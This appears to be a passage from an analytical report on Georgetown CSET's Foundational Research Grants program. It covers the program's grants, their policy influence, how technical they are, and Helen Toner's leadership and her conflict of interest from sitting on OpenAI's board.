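The Python project came closest to a formal government process. In August 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency asked for advice on the security of open-source software. The Python Software Foundation replied that November, and Fiedler led the writing of the sections on PyPI and packaging. CSET's support for his work therefore helped put an expert in a position to advise the government, but the reply came months before the reporting button existed, so the finished system could not have informed it.

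The foundation's 2024 impact report also notes that the White House and the same agency recommended Python as a "memory-safe" language, one that prevents a common class of programming errors, after the foundation answered a federal request for information. This is a poor example of FRG's influence because memory safety is unrelated to malware reporting, and the recommendation may not have resulted from the foundation's response.

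Government representatives attended the Berkeley team's workshops, along with at least three CSET researchers (Steph Batalis, Mina Narayanan and Colin Shea-Blymyer), so officials saw the ideas early and had a chance to change them. There is clearer evidence that policy influenced the paper, since the EU's draft code helped persuade the team to broaden it. American policy moved away from some of the rules the team had drawn on when President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded in January 2025, by which time the paper was mostly complete. Governments did not settle on thresholds in time for the summit in France, and almost a year after it, Jackson and colleagues found that no authoritative and universally accepted set existed.

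The clearest connection within CSET is Mia Hoffmann, a researcher at the center who co-wrote the agent-monitoring report. Her collaboration with a grantee gives CSET someone who can explain the framework to officials, but it is weaker evidence of demand for the work than a citation by an agency with no stake in it would be. The same is true of Partnership on AI's *Building Trust and Defining the Future at PAI's 2025 Partner Forum*, which describes the report as the starting point for a discussion at the organization's own event.

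In its annual report on 2025, CSET credits its achievements to in-house research. CSET reports, for example, that its study of Chinese military contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports. Neither the director's letter nor the summaries of each team's research mention FRG or its grantees' projects. Annual reports are selective, but they are meant to impress supporters, so a clear case of a grant changing policy would have belonged there.

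### How technical are the grants?

CSET describes FRG as a program for "foundational technical topics," but four of the nine grants fit that description awkwardly. The Berkeley and Partnership on AI projects are policy frameworks. The Python grant paid for engineering on a public service, and OpenMined's grant supported an existing international initiative. A critic could reasonably say that CSET's own analysts might have written the frameworks, and that the Python work, however worthwhile, produced no fundamental knowledge about AI.

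In 2023 CSET offered to fund "work on technical topics," which is broader than technical research, and in 2024 it explicitly invited frameworks and even non-technical analysis. A proposal to define risk thresholds therefore fit what CSET had asked for. The frameworks also depend on technical judgments, such as what a capability test can establish or when software can stop an agent safely.

CSET made the Python grant outside its calls, so the reasons for it can't be found there. The grant's connection to AI is indirect. Much AI software is written in Python, and the attack on LiteLLM shows how a malicious package can reach the people who build with language models. CSET could defend the grant under its interest in AI security, but it is hard to describe a reporting button as "foundational". Of the three projects that credited CSET, the Python project is the least like research and has the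 best evidence of practical use.

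## Who has run the program, and how has its leadership changed?

Helen Toner is the only FRG director CSET has named. Since September 2025 she has also run the center, first on an interim basis and then permanently. There is no sign that anyone else has taken over the grants.

### From Open Philanthropy to CSET

Before CSET existed, Toner, an Australian with a degree in chemical engineering, was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where, according to CSET, she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. In 2017 she recommended a $1.5 million grant to the law school at the University of California, Los Angeles, for a fellowship and research on AI governance. She then spent nine months of 2018 in Beijing, learning Mandarin and studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI.

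Helen Toner was part of the team that founded CSET in 2019 and was responsible for strategy. In *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, she recalled that some people thought a center devoted entirely to emerging technology and national security was too ambitious: "A whole organization? Like, four people?"

Toner is not an AI researcher by training, but she has written about the technical subjects that FRG funds. She and Tim Rudner co-wrote a CSET series introducing the main ideas of AI safety. The fifth paper, published in June 2024, was about getting machine-learning systems to estimate their own uncertainty reliably, and FRG funded Rudner to study the same problem in language models. Such ties are common in a small field and can help a funder judge a researcher's work, but they make the lack of a conflict-of-interest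 rule in FRG's calls more important.

### Strategy and grants in one job

In March 2022, the year FRG launched, CSET still called her Director of Strategy. By her 2024 TED talk, she was Director of Strategy and Foundational Research Grants. She may have been running the grants for some time before her title changed.

CSET (2025) gave the fullest description of the job when she was about to leave it for a promotion, writing that she had helped define the center's long-term priorities and had "led a multimillion dollar technical grantmaking function." This is also the best public clue to the program's size, though CSET did not say whether the figure was a total or a yearly amount. If it was the total for the nine grants on the program page, the program awarded at least $2 million, an average of at least $222,000 per grant. Nine grants at the $750,000 limit in the first two calls would have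 come to $6.75 million, so the real total was probably between $2 million and $6.75 million.

There is a good argument for giving both tasks to one person. Technical research takes a year or two, so whoever commissions it has to guess which questions policymakers will be asking by then, which is also a strategy director's job. The same person, knowing the grantees' work, can then help explain it. CSET's page for Toner includes a post about measuring the reliability of machine learning, which presents a Stanford study "supported by CSET funding." The study is almost certainly by Corso and Kochenderfer, the Stanford grantees.

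The list runs from newest to oldest, and its order dates the post before an October 2023 report. CSET did not plan to choose the winners of its 2023 call until that December, so the Stanford team, like the Python Software Foundation, probably received its grant outside the calls. The program had no published procedure for such grants, and its director's judgment presumably mattered even more in awarding them.

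Her policy and grants work sometimes overlapped. In May 2025, while she held the joint post, she gave a House Judiciary subcommittee recommendations for improving security and transparency around American frontier AI. Two of FRG's four areas of interest are keeping models secure and opening private systems to outside scrutiny.

Toner has said little in public about FRG. In a CSET interview about becoming director, she named military and security uses of AI, the workforce and competition with China as areas to pursue, but did not mention the grants. One of her answers comes close to a rationale for them. She said researchers once had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic AI systems and abstract speculation about advanced ones, but can now often do grounded work on advanced systems that exist or could exist in the foreseeable future. She was describing the center's research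 in general, but FRG was set up to fund this kind of work. This change also weakens the case for a separate program, because CSET's own analysts can now study systems that were hypothetical when FRG began.

### The overlap with OpenAI's board

Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and left it in November 2023. A biography from that period, DigiChina's *Helen Toner*, lists both her CSET post and her board seat. CSET launched FRG in 2022, so the two roles overlapped for about 11 to 23 months.

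The most important FRG decision in that period was the 2023 call on assurance. Its results could have hurt OpenAI, which sells general-purpose systems, if they had shown convincingly that nobody can make such systems safe enough for high-stakes use. If CSET kept to its timetable, Toner was on OpenAI's board while FRG wrote the call, discussed ideas with applicants and received their proposals, but she left about two weeks before FRG picked the winners.

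It is harder to tell whether she oversaw grants on outside scrutiny of AI companies while she was on the board, because CSET does not date those grants. FRG has funded such work, including the Stanford project on what access auditors need. The 2024 call on model releases came after she had left the board.

Several facts make the conflict less serious. Only universities and nonprofit research organizations could lead projects under the calls, so OpenAI could not have won a grant. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. Toner was also willing to criticize OpenAI publicly while on its board. A CSET report she co-wrote in October 2023 described complaints about the safety and ethics of OpenAI's launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

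A conflict of interest can exist without favoritism. A board member may know confidential things about a company's models that affect which research looks worth funding, and an applicant may hesitate to propose work that would embarrass that company. The usual remedy is for the person to step aside from certain decisions, which goes further than the disclosure CSET requires. Toner may have done so privately, but CSET does not state on FRG's page who would decide in her place.

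### Three heads of the center

CSET has had three permanent heads, and FRG began under the second. Jason Matheny led the center from its founding until he left for the White House in February 2021. Jordan Schneider told Toner in a ChinaTalk interview that he thought CSET existed only because Matheny had persuaded funders to take its subject seriously.

Dewey Murdick, who had come from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative to be CSET's founding director of data science, succeeded Matheny as director in July 2021. When he stepped down in September 2025, CSET (2025) credited him with "nearly five years" in charge. He had been director for a little over four years, and about four and a half had passed since Matheny left, so Murdick probably ran the center in the interim before he had the title. FRG launched and issued its 2023 and 2024 calls while he led CSET.

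Toner succeeded him as interim executive director on September 2, 2025, and was still interim when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026. Georgetown Tech & Society's profile of her, *Helen Toner*, still listed her as interim in May, though it may have been out of date. A post by Toner shows that her appointment was permanent by early June, and CSET's staff list called her Executive Director by July. There seems to have been no formal announcement of the permanent appointment, as there was for the interim one, so its exact date is uncertain.

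### Who else has worked on the grants

In July 2026, almost a year after Toner took over the center, CSET still named her as FRG's director, "with support from Andrea Guerrero." CSET's *Our Team* lists Guerrero as the center's Financial Operations Manager, so she probably helps with budgets and payments rather than with judging research.

Kendrea Beers was closer to the research, and is the only person besides Toner whom CSET has publicly connected with the substance of FRG's work. She has a master's degree in AI and came to CSET for a year through the Horizon fellowship, which places people with technical backgrounds in policy jobs. She then became a research analyst on the Foundational Research Grants team and the CyberAI Project, according to CSET's *Kendrea Beers*. She co-wrote CSET's January 2026 report on automated AI research with Toner, but was no longer on the staff list by July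 2026. She now investigates AI grants for Longview Philanthropy, whose *Kendrea Beers* describes her CSET work as "research and grantmaking in AI governance."

An undated CSET job advertisement suggests that the center once planned a larger operation. On Think Tanks' *Business Operations and Management Specialist* describes someone who would help an "AIRS Program Director" award up to six new grants a year by checking proposals against scoring criteria, organizing events for grantees, and tracking their reports and publications. Georgetown's research office would review and issue the awards. CSET did not explain the abbreviation. AIRS could be an early name for FRG, since the public record contains no other CSET program of technical grants, but it could also be a separate plan that was never carried out. If AIRS was FRG, the center had scoring criteria that it has never published, and its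 nine grants since 2022 average about two a year, well below the maximum of six.

CSET has not advertised for a new FRG director. In October 2026, it was looking for two research leads, student assistants and a part-time recruiter, but nobody to run the grants. CSET's *Who We Are* page still listed FRG among the center's initiatives in September 2026, but this is weak evidence that the program is active, because the same page referred readers to the 2023 annual report for an account of CSET's "recent efforts."

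### A new director of analysis and a new team

Cara LaPointe's appointment as Director of Analysis in early 2026 does not seem to have changed who runs FRG, although her background is close to the program's first area of interest. She co-founded a Johns Hopkins University institute devoted to the assurance of autonomous systems and later directed strategic assessment for the US Navy. Seldon's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role* does not connect her with the grants, and CSET left Toner's name on the FRG page after LaPointe arrived. The post does not seem to include running FRG, since LaPointe's predecessor, Igor Mikolic-Torreira, had the same title while Toner ran the program.

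A new in-house team is the change most likely to affect FRG. Six weeks after Toner became interim director, CSET advertised for someone to lead research on frontier AI (*Research or Senior Fellow*, 2025). The team would build on the work of FRG and other parts of the center, and its leader would report to the Director of Analysis. According to CSET's *Frontier AI Research Lead*, the team will study AI agents, conflicting evidence about what models can do, Chinese frontier AI efforts, and how much computing power the most advanced systems need. FRG also covers agents and frontier risks.

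The team would not be an exact replacement for FRG, because its leader would write reports and brief officials, while FRG grantees can run experiments. But the two compete for money. The largest award under FRG's first two calls would cover a CSET senior fellow's salary, at $160,000 to $190,000 a year, for four years or slightly more, before benefits. In October 2026, CSET was still looking for the team's leader, a year after it first advertised the job.

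### What the double role means for a small program

CSET has not discussed how Toner's promotion affects FRG, so what follows is inference. The clearest benefit is that the person who knows the grants best now decides what the center works on. She can ask an analyst to turn a grantee's findings into a briefing, or use the findings in her own testimony. As head of the center, she is better placed than anyone to strengthen FRG's link with policymakers, which has been weak.

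Toner has less time for FRG because she also has to manage a staff of about 50 and raise a budget without the donor that once supplied most of it. FRG relies on conversations with applicants to choose projects, and these are hard to delegate when the program has so few staff. The apparent delay in the call on internal deployment may already be a result, but a lack of money or an out-of-date web page would explain it equally well.

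FRG's director also has less supervision than before. While Murdick was in charge, someone senior to her could question her choice of a topic or a grantee. Now the only people above her are at the university, where the dean of the School of Foreign Service has much else to oversee. This would matter less if outside reviewers were known to take part in the decisions.

The program depends heavily on one person's interests. Toner told ChinaTalk that she came from the AI safety community, but that most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled," or convinced that AI as capable as people is coming soon. FRG's long-term focus is closer to her outlook than to theirs. A director from another part of the center might keep the grants but change their subject, or spend the money on more analysts. Open Philanthropy once worried about what would happen to CSET without Matheny, but the center continued after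 he left. FRG has not yet had to continue without its first director.
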